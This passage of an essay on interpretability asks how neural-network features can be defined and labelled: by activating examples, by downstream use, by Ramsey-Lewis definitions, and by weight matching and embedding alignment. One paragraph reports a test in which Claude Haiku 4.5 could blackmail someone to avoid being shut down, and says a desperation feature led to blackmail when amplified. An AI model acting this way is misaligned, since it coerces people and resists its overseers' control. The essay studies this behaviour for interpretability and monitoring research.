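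This chain of labels becomes circular if researchers then use A's label to interpret the features downstream. *Circuit Tracing* makes this possible because it sometimes labels features in the middle layers using the features connected to them, whether upstream or downstream. Labels can also change how people read a feature's activating examples. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, Goel, Kauvar and Turner found a feature whose activating examples seemed to be about blue. After seeing that it fed features for RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, they concluded that the examples were about the three colours as a group. They may well be right, but the examples are no longer independent evidence for the new label.

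An example from arithmetic shows how a wrong label could spread. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They first thought it was active whenever the sum ends in 5, because a 5 tended to follow in its activating examples. If we used this mistaken label to interpret an upstream feature for numbers ending in 6, we might conclude that the upstream feature helps with all sums ending in 5, including 17 + 28, where neither number ends in 6. The researchers could correct the label by running all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when each feature was active, but no such complete list of inputs exists for a feature about desperation or refusal.

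A feature usually has many downstream neighbours, which gives some protection against wrong labels. If ten neighbours' labels each have an independent 80% chance of being right, at least six will be right about 97% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since the labels usually come from the same method and collection of texts. If that collection contains a lot of computer code, for example, all ten labels may describe what the neighbours do in code and leave out what they do elsewhere.

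Interventions can expose these errors because they measure the model's answer, which doesn't depend on any label. But they don't confirm every detail, since the hex experiment would have had the same result if A were used for all numerical colour codes, including RGB codes.

### Output tokens as anchors

We could avoid the circle by reversing the bottom-up account. A feature in the last layer affects the output tokens directly, so we can label it by the tokens it promotes. We can then label a feature one layer earlier by the last-layer features and tokens it affects, and continue back towards the input. Each label would depend only on the output tokens and the labels in later layers. Errors would still accumulate, but towards the input.

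Researchers often skip the intermediate labels and compare a feature's decoder directly with the output tokens. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature, let the model write text, and asked a second language model to pick out that text from three sets using only the feature's description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma-2, the second model chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on activating examples and 56.5% with descriptions based on the decoder. The direct comparison works less well in early layers, where features act mainly through other features. It also can't describe a feature that has no natural expression in words, such as one that tracks position in a text.

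The tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses can even help to find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from these tokens for features with no known activating examples. They activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from the outputs of neuron layers. Some of these successes may be luck, because they tried about 1,600 prompts per feature and needed only one to work.

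For features that act indirectly, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each input token contributes to a feature's activation, and how much the feature contributes to each likely output token by any route. It then groups features with similar estimates and has a language model describe each group. The method doesn't use the labels on neighbouring features, so it avoids the evidential circularity.

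One test of the method used a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Llama 3.1 8B answered with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of a capital city instead made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Both results fit the labels. But two features can have the same effects on questions about capitals and different effects elsewhere, so the groups may not hold for other kinds of prompts. Like attribution graphs, the method also ignores influence on attention patterns.

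Sometimes a simpler method is enough. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of individual features, based mainly on activating examples, and asked it to group the features without information about the edges between them. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". Amplifying these groups made the correct answer more likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure. Activating examples seem to work well for intermediate steps that have names, but less well for steps in a calculation.

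### Meaning as use

Lewis Smith, the Google DeepMind researcher whose essay supplied the loop counter example, gives a more fundamental reason to look downstream. Smith adapts an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. On this view, a feature's downstream connections are part of what makes it that feature, as well as evidence about what it represents.

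Smith's main example comes from circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next word should be "does" rather than "do", because the subject is "athlete". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) traced such circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect where the clause ends, so that this information is available there. In similar circuits, Smith found features that acted as general detectors of singular or plural nouns but whose strongest activating examples suggested something narrower. For example, one such feature might be most active on plural words for professions in news reports. Someone looking only at those examples might label it "professions in the news", but in the agreement circuit it makes "do" more likely than "does", as a general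 plural detector would. Smith argues that the narrower pattern in the examples doesn't give the feature a narrower meaning in this circuit.

One objection is that features can have several uses. In the acronym prompt, the features for "Digital" matter because the word starts with D. In a sentence about digital cameras, the same features would presumably help the model write about electronics. If use determines meaning, the features mean something different in each case and have no single identity. Smith largely accepts this, and doesn't think a feature needs to have the same meaning throughout the network.

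A label based on a feature's role in one circuit might not apply in another. Goel, Kauvar and Turner examined several features related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it, and only that one led to blackmail when the researchers amplified it. Someone who wanted to monitor that feature would need to know that it has the same role in other situations.

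It is still unclear how much a feature's role varies. Marks and colleagues found that the circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("that the managers like") overlaps heavily with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("near the cars"), but less with the one for simple sentences. Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped the texts that activate a feature according to which earlier features and attention heads contributed. They found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. But these groups reflect different causes, and a feature with several causes can still have one effect. Many features can also share a role. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

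Some of the variation may come from describing features' roles too narrowly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares features to values and pointers in a computer program. A value-like feature carries much the same information in every context, so we would expect it to have similar effects on the output. A pointer-like feature might support copying, in which case it performs the same operation each time but promotes different words depending on the text to be copied.

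We could extend this idea by identifying a feature with the complete rule that gives its effect in each context. Features A and B would then be distinct because they have different effects on the question about grass, and each would have a single identity even if no short label fitted it. But nobody can test every context. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) makes a more limited comparison, using a factual edit to find features whose role in the attribution graph changes.

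A loop counter is harder to identify with any approach that relies on output tokens. Suppose a network repeats an operation three times, and one feature counts the repetitions while another activates when the count reaches three. We identify the counter by how it increases by one with each repetition and activates the second feature at three, since the network's input and output don't identify it. But we only recognize the second feature as a limit because its input is a count. Neither feature can be identified independently, so we have to identify them together and check whether the proposed procedure predicts what the network does.

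## Whether a feature can be defined purely by its relations to other features

Identifying the loop counter and its limit is circular, since we recognise each by what it does to the other. Philosophers of science have long faced the same problem, because theories tend to introduce new terms together, connected by laws, and we often can't explain one term without using the rest. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, suggested a way to handle such terms in 1929, and the American philosopher David Lewis turned it into a method of definition in 1970. The method defines all the new terms at once, by their relations to each other and to things we already understand.

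### Defining several terms at once

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis (1970) divides a theory's vocabulary into T-terms, which the theory introduces, and O-terms, which we understood before the theory came along, whether or not they describe observations. For a neural network, the O-terms could include the pixels or tokens, the outputs, and ordinary words such as "layer" and "increase".

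Here is a theory of the looping network, with "counter" and "limit" as its T-terms:

The counter is 0 when an input arrives, and each repetition of the operation raises it by 1. When the counter reaches 3, the limit becomes active, and the network then produces its output.

We can write the whole theory as T[counter, limit]. If we replace the two T-terms with variables, we get T[x, y], which is true of some pairs of things inside the network and false of others. The Ramsey sentence is the claim that at least one pair makes it true:

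∃x ∃y T[x, y]

In words, there are two internal variables, x and y, such that x is 0 when an input arrives, x rises by 1 with each repetition, y becomes active when x reaches 3, and the network produces its output when y becomes active. This Ramsey sentence no longer contains the words "counter" and "limit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that a Ramsey sentence keeps all the testable content of the original theory, because it implies exactly the same statements in the old vocabulary.

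The Ramsey sentence doesn't define the missing words. Lewis does that by adding the condition that only one pair fits. The counter is then the x that, together with some y, forms the only pair that satisfies T. For a theory with n new terms, the definition of the first one is

t₁ = ιy₁ ∃y₂ … ∃yₙ ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ (T[x₁, …, xₙ] ↔ (x₁ = y₁ & … & xₙ = yₙ))

The symbol ι means "the one and only". The part in brackets means that a list of n things satisfies the theory exactly when it is the list y₁, …, yₙ. The other terms name the other members of the same list. No T-term appears on the right-hand side, so the definition isn't circular, even though it characterises the counter by its relation to the limit.

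Lewis holds that if no list satisfies the theory, the terms it defines name nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. He makes an exception if a list comes close enough, which matters for neural networks because descriptions of them are rarely exact.

The harder case is when several lists satisfy the theory. Suppose the network keeps two copies of the counter. Lewis argues that "counter" then names nothing, because any choice between the copies would be arbitrary. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap was more permissive, proposing only that if anything satisfies the theory, its terms name things that do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis later gave up the assumption that scientific theories generally define their terms uniquely. Carnap's answer seems more useful for two identical counters. Researchers can treat the copies as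 a single unit, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the features for "Digital". The choice matters much more when the lists imply different accounts of how the network works.

One of Lewis's examples resembles a neural network. A theory describes a machine by rules such as "in state 1, this input produces that output and puts the machine in state 2". At first, the states are known only by their roles in these rules. Later, someone works out the mechanism and finds the arrangements of parts that follow the rules. If no other set of arrangements in the mechanism also follows the rules, the definition implies that state 1 is a certain arrangement of parts, without a separate assumption. Lewis also applied the method to mental states, treating common-sense psychology as the theory that introduces them.

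Interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, so in principle they can search for a second set of internal variables that satisfies the same theory. Whether they find one depends on what they count as an internal variable.

### A railway map without names

Lewis's definitions rely on O-terms to connect the pattern to the world. In the *Aufbau* (1928), Carnap considered how much could be defined using the pattern alone. His main example, quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a map of the Eurasian railway network that shows stations as dots and the lines between them, but no names or true distances. Carnap asks whether we could work out which dot is which station by inspecting the real railways.

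We would begin with the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose there are twenty junctions with eight lines each. For each one, we count the stations on each line before the next junction. Two junctions will rarely have the same eight numbers. If they do, we compare their neighbouring junctions by how many lines meet there and whether they connect directly to each other. Once we have identified the junctions, we can identify the remaining stations by their positions between junctions.

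This works because real railway networks are irregular. On a circular line with evenly spaced, identical stations, every dot would have the same description. Carnap accepts that two stations might be indistinguishable on the map, and would then add relations from geography or any other science. If no scientific relation distinguished them, Carnap thought there would be no objective difference between them.

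Even a perfectly irregular railway map only gives each station a unique description, such as "the only eight-line junction next to two seven-line junctions". To learn that this station is Moscow, someone has to look at the real railway and read a sign. Similarly, the edges in a network of features without anchors may distinguish every node from every other without indicating that any of them represents a curve or a colour.

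A graph with four nodes is enough to show where the method breaks down and how an anchor repairs it. Suppose A excites B and C, and B and C both excite D, all with a weight of 1:

A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D

A is the only node with no incoming edge, and D is the only one with no outgoing edge, so their relations identify them. B and C each have one edge from A and one to D. Swapping their names leaves the list of edges unchanged, so no description in terms of edges can tell them apart.

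In Lewis's terms, two lists satisfy the theory, (A, B, C, D) and (A, C, B, D). Under the strict rule, none of the four names would refer to anything, even though A and D occupy the same places in both lists. "A" and "D" can still refer if we define them with a weaker theory that doesn't distinguish the middle nodes.

Suppose that the red value of a pixel also excites B, but not C. B is then the node that receives input from both A and the red value, and C is the node that receives input from A alone. This one anchor identifies both nodes, although it connects only to B. In a larger graph, a few anchors may therefore identify many features if the rest of the graph is irregular enough. An anchor attached to A or D would not have helped, because swapping B and C leaves A and D in place.

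### Newman's objection

So far we have assumed that we know what the edges are. Bertrand Russell tried to do without this assumption in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He argued that we can know only the structure of the external world. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of one are related exactly when their counterparts in the other are. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, even though the members and relations are of different kinds.

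The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, pointed out that we know almost nothing about the world if we know only that some relation gives it a certain structure. In logic, a relation can be any set of pairs, so we can always construct one with that structure as long as the world contains the right number of things.

For example, take any four neurons n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ in InceptionV1. Let R be the relation that holds between n₁ and n₂, n₁ and n₃, n₂ and n₄, and n₃ and n₄, and between no other pairs. Under R, these neurons have exactly the structure of our four-node graph. The claim that four neurons stand in some relation with this structure is therefore equivalent to the claim that the network has at least four neurons.

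Newman anticipated the objection that R is just a list of pairs and that only real relations should count. Suppose we want a relation that connects one of four objects to the other three. If we name the objects a, α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" connects a to the others, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. One could then count only important relations, but Newman saw no way to judge importance when we know only which things the relations connect.

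Newman's own solution was to allow that we know one relation directly. He proposed causal proximity, which means roughly that two events are next to each other in space and time. The claim that the world has a certain structure with respect to that relation is substantial and could be false. But then we no longer know only structure, and Newman noted that someone might ask why we can't know other things directly too.

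Carnap ran into the same difficulty in the *Aufbau* when he tried to define even the system's basic relation by structure alone. His remedy was to consider only "founded" relations, those that correspond to something a person can experience. This restriction makes sense, but Carnap wanted to treat "founded" as a purely logical term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody in the recent literature on logical concepts would accept that. Lewis avoids the problem by letting ordinary relational terms keep their meaning. For example, "is bigger than" has the same meaning for hidden things as for visible ones, and nobody may reinterpret it to make a theory true.

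Some philosophers think the objection is weaker than its reputation suggests. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman fails to show that structural knowledge is uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. If we know only that some relations or other exist, then we do know only how many objects there are. But if we know the structure of particular relations, we know how the objects are related, though not which objects they are. This second kind of knowledge is substantial, and Carnap's map provides it.

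The graph of a neural network fits the second reading. "Has a weight of 0.3 on" is a particular relation. The network's arithmetic fixes it, and we can confirm its effect by intervening, so we can't replace it with an arbitrary list of pairs. Newman's objection is therefore weak as long as the nodes are neurons.

Relations to other features are not enough to define a feature if researchers can count any function of a layer's activations as one. Suppose that a layer produces a different list of activations for every input. Any property of the input is then some function of those activations, so a researcher can find "features" in the layer whose values match the nodes of any graph that computes something from the input. Philosophers have a similar result about Ramsey sentences. If we place no limits on which properties count, a theory's Ramsey sentence is true whenever the theory fits everything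 observable and there are enough unobserved things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A hypothesis about features therefore needs restrictions on both nodes and edges. For instance, researchers might require each feature to be a direction and each edge to be a weight or the measured effect of an intervention. How many rival descriptions meet such restrictions is an empirical question, and researchers have counted them in small networks.

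### The symmetries of a network

Even with fixed relations, we can change some of a network's weights without changing anything that it computes. Consider a ReLU layer between two sets of weights:

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the input, y is the output, W₁ and W₂ contain the weights, and b₁ and b₂ contain constants. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, we can replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ restores the original order, and the output stays the same for every input. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa calculate in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) that a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings.

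We can also rescale each neuron without changing the network's output. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so dividing a neuron's outgoing weights by c cancels the effect of multiplying its incoming weights and constant by c.

Reordering the neurons doesn't affect a relational definition, because each neuron keeps its edges. But swapping B and C leaves the graph identical, so the two nodes play the same role within a single network and their relations can't distinguish them.

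Scaling can hide a swap of this kind. Suppose B has a weight of 2 from A and a weight of 1 to D, while C has a weight of 1 from A and a weight of 2 to D. B and C have different weights but the same effect on D. When A's activation is 3, B's is 6 and it adds 6 × 1 = 6 to D, while C's is 3 and it adds 3 × 2 = 6. Halving B's incoming weight and doubling its outgoing weight makes B an exact copy of C, so the two nodes play the same role and differ only in the units of their activations. A relational definition should therefore use quantities that scaling doesn't affect, such as the product of the weights along a path.

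Layers without their own nonlinear function allow much more freedom because, as the first section showed, we can apply any invertible matrix M to the layer and undo M in the next set of weights. In a 512-dimensional layer, scaling involves 512 free choices, one per neuron, while M contains 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers. The residual stream of a transformer is close to this case, so a single coordinate of it is a poor candidate for a feature, whatever its edges are.

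Some relations between features, such as the virtual weight, stay the same even under a change of basis. The virtual weight is e · d for an upstream decoder d and a downstream encoder e. A change of basis M turns the decoder into Md and the encoder into (M⁻¹)ᵀe, which leaves their product unchanged. In the earlier example, where d was (1, 0, 2) and e was (0.5, 3, 0.25), doubling the first coordinate of the stream turns d into (2, 0, 2) and e into (0.25, 3, 0.25), and the virtual weight is still 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. Relations between features on either side of the stream can therefore help to identify them, even though the stream's coordinates are arbitrary. The features themselves must still come from another source, such as the neurons or a transcoder.

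### Matching neurons by their weights

If a neuron's relations identify it, we should be able to find its counterpart in a separately trained network by comparing the weights. Ainsworth and colleagues developed a method for doing this in order to merge networks. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights usually learn to perform equally well, yet averaging their weights gives a poor network. One reason is that neuron 7 in one network may correspond to neuron 312 in the other, so the researchers reorder the second network's neurons before averaging the weights.

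A small example shows why matching each layer once isn't enough. Suppose the first layer of network A has two neurons, whose weights on two pixels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first layer of network B has two neurons with weights (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2). To compare two neurons, we multiply their weights entry by entry and add up the results. Pairing the neurons in their original order gives a total of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while pairing the first neuron of each network with the second neuron of the other gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so we should swap B's neurons.

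In the next layer, one neuron in A has weights of (1, −1) on the first layer, and one in B has weights of (−1, 1). Compared directly, these neurons score −2 and look like opposites. After we swap B's first-layer neurons, B's weights become (1, −1) and the score is 2, a perfect match. The right way to match neurons in the second layer therefore depends on how we matched them in the first. The first layer's matching also depends on the second's, because the method compares outgoing weights as well as incoming ones.

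This is procedural circularity in a precise form. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best reordering of all layers together is NP-hard once a network has more than two sets of weights, and that no efficient method can guarantee to come within a fixed factor of the best answer. But if the neighbouring layers are held fixed, finding the best order for one layer is a standard problem with a fast solution. Their procedure is as follows:

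1. Start by assuming that the neurons already correspond in their original order.
2. Choose a layer, and score every pair of neurons by the match between their incoming weights plus the match between their outgoing weights, using the current order of the neighbouring layers.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder the layer accordingly.
4. Do the same for the other layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

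No step can lower the total score, and there are only finitely many orders, so the procedure always stops. It might stop at a solution that no change to a single layer can improve, even though a better one exists. The input pixels and output classes, at the two ends of the chain, keep their places throughout.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested the result by measuring the loss barrier between the networks. They mixed the weights in different proportions, from all A to all B, and recorded how far the error rose above the average error of the two originals. This is a fair test because the matching used only weights, while the barrier depends on how the mixed network performs on images, so a set of pairings could agree well on weights and still produce a useless mixture.

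The barrier fell to zero for networks that classify handwritten digits and for wide versions of the ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The matching usually took a few seconds to a few minutes. Matching also helped with networks trained on different data. When two networks trained on opposite mixtures of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset were merged, the result had a lower test loss than either original, though not a higher accuracy.

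The researchers also tried matching neurons by their activations on the training images. This avoids the circularity because each layer can be matched separately. The results were about as good as those from weights. This agreement is encouraging because one method uses only relations and the other uses only responses to inputs, but similar barriers don't prove that the two methods paired the same neurons.

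On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67% but did not remove it. Matching also failed to remove the barrier for networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10 and for networks early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering could connect, so whether matching works depends on how networks are trained as well as on their design.

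They suggest that the failures in narrow networks may occur because the procedure misses a good reordering of the neurons, or because the networks differ by more than the order of their neurons. Superposition would be one such difference. If one network spreads a feature over three neurons and another spreads it over five, no one-to-one pairing of neurons will match the two networks, however well their features correspond.

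The original algorithm has a further weakness when merging more than two networks, because it matches each network to the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a poor network, since the others have not been matched yet. It instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, so that eight networks become four, two and finally one. Each round of matching therefore has a working network as its reference. An iterative method can handle mutual dependence, but it needs a sensible description to start from.

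Weight matching does not label neurons. It may show that neuron 7 in one network corresponds to neuron 312 in another, but not that either detects curves. If researchers have already labelled the first neuron, they can try the same label on the second. They would still need to check it with images, because the original label could be wrong and matching would not reveal the error.

### Translating embeddings without pairs

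Weight matching has a considerable advantage because both networks receive the same pixels. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a case without shared inputs. A text embedding model turns a passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings are close together. Two models generally give the same passage completely different lists. The researchers wanted to translate from one model's space to the other's using a set of embeddings from each, with no text embedded by both.

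As with the railway map, this method depends on irregularity. If the embeddings formed a perfectly round cloud, we could rotate it by any angle without changing its shape or the similarity between any two points, so no amount of data would reveal the correct rotation. But if some topics form dense clusters and others are spread out, a wrong rotation will put clusters where the other model has none.

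Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to map both sets of embeddings into a shared space and back out into either of the original ones. Discriminator networks are trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to make them fail. The discriminators also compare the two sets inside the shared space. Training also requires an embedding to return almost unchanged after going into the shared space and back to its own model, or to the other model and back. The similarities between translated embeddings should be consistent with those in the target space.

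Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions and Wikipedia text. To test it, they translated an embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings in the target space came from the same passage. Between models with different underlying architectures, it did for 82% to 100% of passages, compared with almost none without translation. A standard matching method also failed, even though it had access to the set of possible matches.

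Results vary widely outside these conditions, and the table gives some of the best and worst cases. The average rank is the mean position of the correct passage when the 8,192 candidates are ordered by similarity, so 1 is perfect and about 4,096 is chance.

| Translation | Test texts | Correct passage nearest | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia text | 99% | 1.2 |
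| E5 to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia text | 82% | 2.6 |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 60% | 23 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 1% | 1,414 |
| CLIP to Granite | Questions and Wikipedia text | 72% | 4.5 |
| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia text | 0% | 3,233 |

CLIP, unlike the other models, was trained partly on images. Its poor results may mean that its space has a different shape, in which case relations alone would not be enough to align it. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs for each pair of models, so not every run found the right answer from the relations. For translations from GTE to GTR, removing any one of the main requirements they tested reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero. Reducing the GTE training set to 50,000 embeddings still gave 81%, but reducing it to 10,000 gave only 1%.

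Jha and colleagues regard their results as evidence that text models trained in the same way converge on a universal structure. The results support this fairly well for the ordinary text models they tested, on text similar to the training data, but they don't show that the models share individual features. Two embedding spaces can have nearly the same overall shape even if the networks that produced them use different circuits to compute the embeddings. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations, the same kind of map as the matrix M. It therefore treats the difference between two models as a change of basis, and a change of basis doesn't determine which directions are the features.

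The translated points also remain unlabelled until someone uses the target model, which the researchers could query with any text. To find the topic of an unknown tweet, they translated its embedding and looked for the nearest topic name in the target space. With a tool that turns embeddings back into text, they recovered some information about up to 80% of a sample of emails, as judged by a language model. The topic names and texts on the target side served as anchors. Without them, the researchers could have aligned the two sets of embeddings perfectly and still not have known which region was about sport.

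## How many feature-and-circuit descriptions fit the same network

Under Lewis's strict rule, "counter" and "limit" refer to something only if a single pair of internal variables fits the theory. In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can list the candidates and count how many fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and usually found a great many that fit.

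They split an explanation into a circuit and a mapping. A circuit is any part of the network's graph with at least one path from an input to an output. A mapping translates neuron activations into the values of variables in a simpler algorithm. For example, it might translate any activation above 0.5 as "at least one input is on". The mapping therefore defines the features that the circuit connects.

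### Testing an explanation

The function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two neurons are enough to compute it:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(2A + 2B − 1)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

We read the output as 1 if y is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise.

| Inputs (A, B) | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

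To test a circuit, we delete everything outside it and measure its circuit error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network:

circuit error = 1 − (number of inputs with the same output) / (number of inputs)

If we keep only h₁, the output is wrong for (1, 1), where y becomes 6, so the error is 1/4. A perfect circuit has an error of 0.

We can test whether a mapping is consistent, meaning that running the network and then translating its activations gives the same values as translating first and then following the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is "OR and not AND", where OR is 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND is 1 if both are. One mapping treats h₁ as OR (above 0.5) and h₂ as AND (above 2). Another treats h₁ as AND (above 1.5) and h₂ as OR (above 0.5). Both are consistent for all four pairs of inputs, even though they swap what the two neurons represent. Consistency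 does rule out treating both neurons as OR, because (0, 1) and (1, 1) would then give the algorithm the same values but need different outputs.

An interchange intervention is a stronger test. We run the network on a base input, but replace one internal state with the value it has on a source input. We then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h₂ gives y = 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3, so the network outputs 0. If h₂ is AND, the swap changes AND from 0 to 1 and the algorithm also outputs 0. If h₂ is OR, its value is 1 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the algorithm outputs 1, which doesn't match the network.

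Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the two outputs match. For swaps of h₂, the outputs match on all 16 pairs under the first mapping but only 6 under the second, so the intervention distinguishes two explanations that consistency could not.

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, express its central condition as an equation:

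τ(result of intervention i in the network) = result of intervention ω(i) in the algorithm

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the interventions. IIA is a partial check of this condition, because it compares only outputs and uses only internal states that some input produces.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

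They first listed every circuit and found 85 perfect ones. For each, they worked forward from the inputs and assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron, keeping all the consistent combinations. This gave 45,543 combinations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They then started from the algorithm instead, choosing two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching every possible group of neurons for the intermediate gates. This gave 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

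These totals include many near-duplicates. We can see this in a second XOR network of the same size, for which the researchers list some of the explanations in full. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 consistent interpretations. One circuit had 24 interpretations, but these use only six sets of thresholds. Interpretations with the same thresholds give every neuron the same value on every input, and differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that never occur. For example, suppose P means "not both inputs are on" and Q means "neither input is on". The gates "not P" and "neither P nor Q" differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which would require the inputs to be both on and both off.

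Even so, the six remaining interpretations conflict. In three of them, the first neuron in the first layer represents "not both" and the second represents "neither". The other three reverse these roles.

Interventions settle this conflict. The researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR on the same network, and four of them had mappings with an IIA of 1, for a total of twelve mappings. In all twelve, the second neuron carries AND or its negation, while the first and third carry OR or its negation. The four formulas also form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in which value of each variable we call 0 and which we call 1. The remaining choices are mostly which of the two OR neurons to use and whether to include a second-layer neuron that has already computed XOR. These alternatives seem closer to the two copies of a counter than to rival theories of the network. The two tests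 aren't exactly comparable, since the consistency test deletes the rest of the network and the intervention test keeps it, but the results suggest that the number of serious rivals is far smaller than the headline counts.

Larger networks allowed many more explanations. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of consistent interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. The interpretation counts are lower bounds because the researchers examined only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network.

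Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. One likely reason is that a network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons. Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

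### Mappings that fit any algorithm

So far, each variable in the algorithm has corresponded to one or more whole neurons. If a network represents features as directions, we need to change coordinates before making a swap. We do this with an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. We then swap some of those coordinates, undo the conversion and run the rest of the network.

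Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
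- In every layer, some list of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Some networks may not meet the theorem's conditions on activations, but Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models nearly do. Roughly, the theorem holds because the alignment map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. As in Newman's objection, an unrestricted map can find any variable we like, because every input has its own list of activations. After a swap, the map can also convert the new combination of values into activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. A perfect IIA is therefore weak evidence about how the network normally computes its answer.

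The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map in practice, so the researchers trained some. In the first task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. For example, the answer is yes for (circle, circle) and (star, star), and also for (circle, star) and (square, star). One candidate algorithm judges each pair separately and then compares the judgments. When the alignment maps were rotations, IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer, which would suggest that the separate judgments were no longer available there. With flexible non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. It exceeded 80% even for untrained networks with random weights.

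For another algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the maps were not powerful enough to use it. The "any algorithm" claim is therefore about whether a suitable map exists, and training won't always find one.

The researchers then studied Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Ann and Bo were in the kitchen, and Bo handed the knife to", a model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm checks whether the person acting was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which cannot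 do the task.

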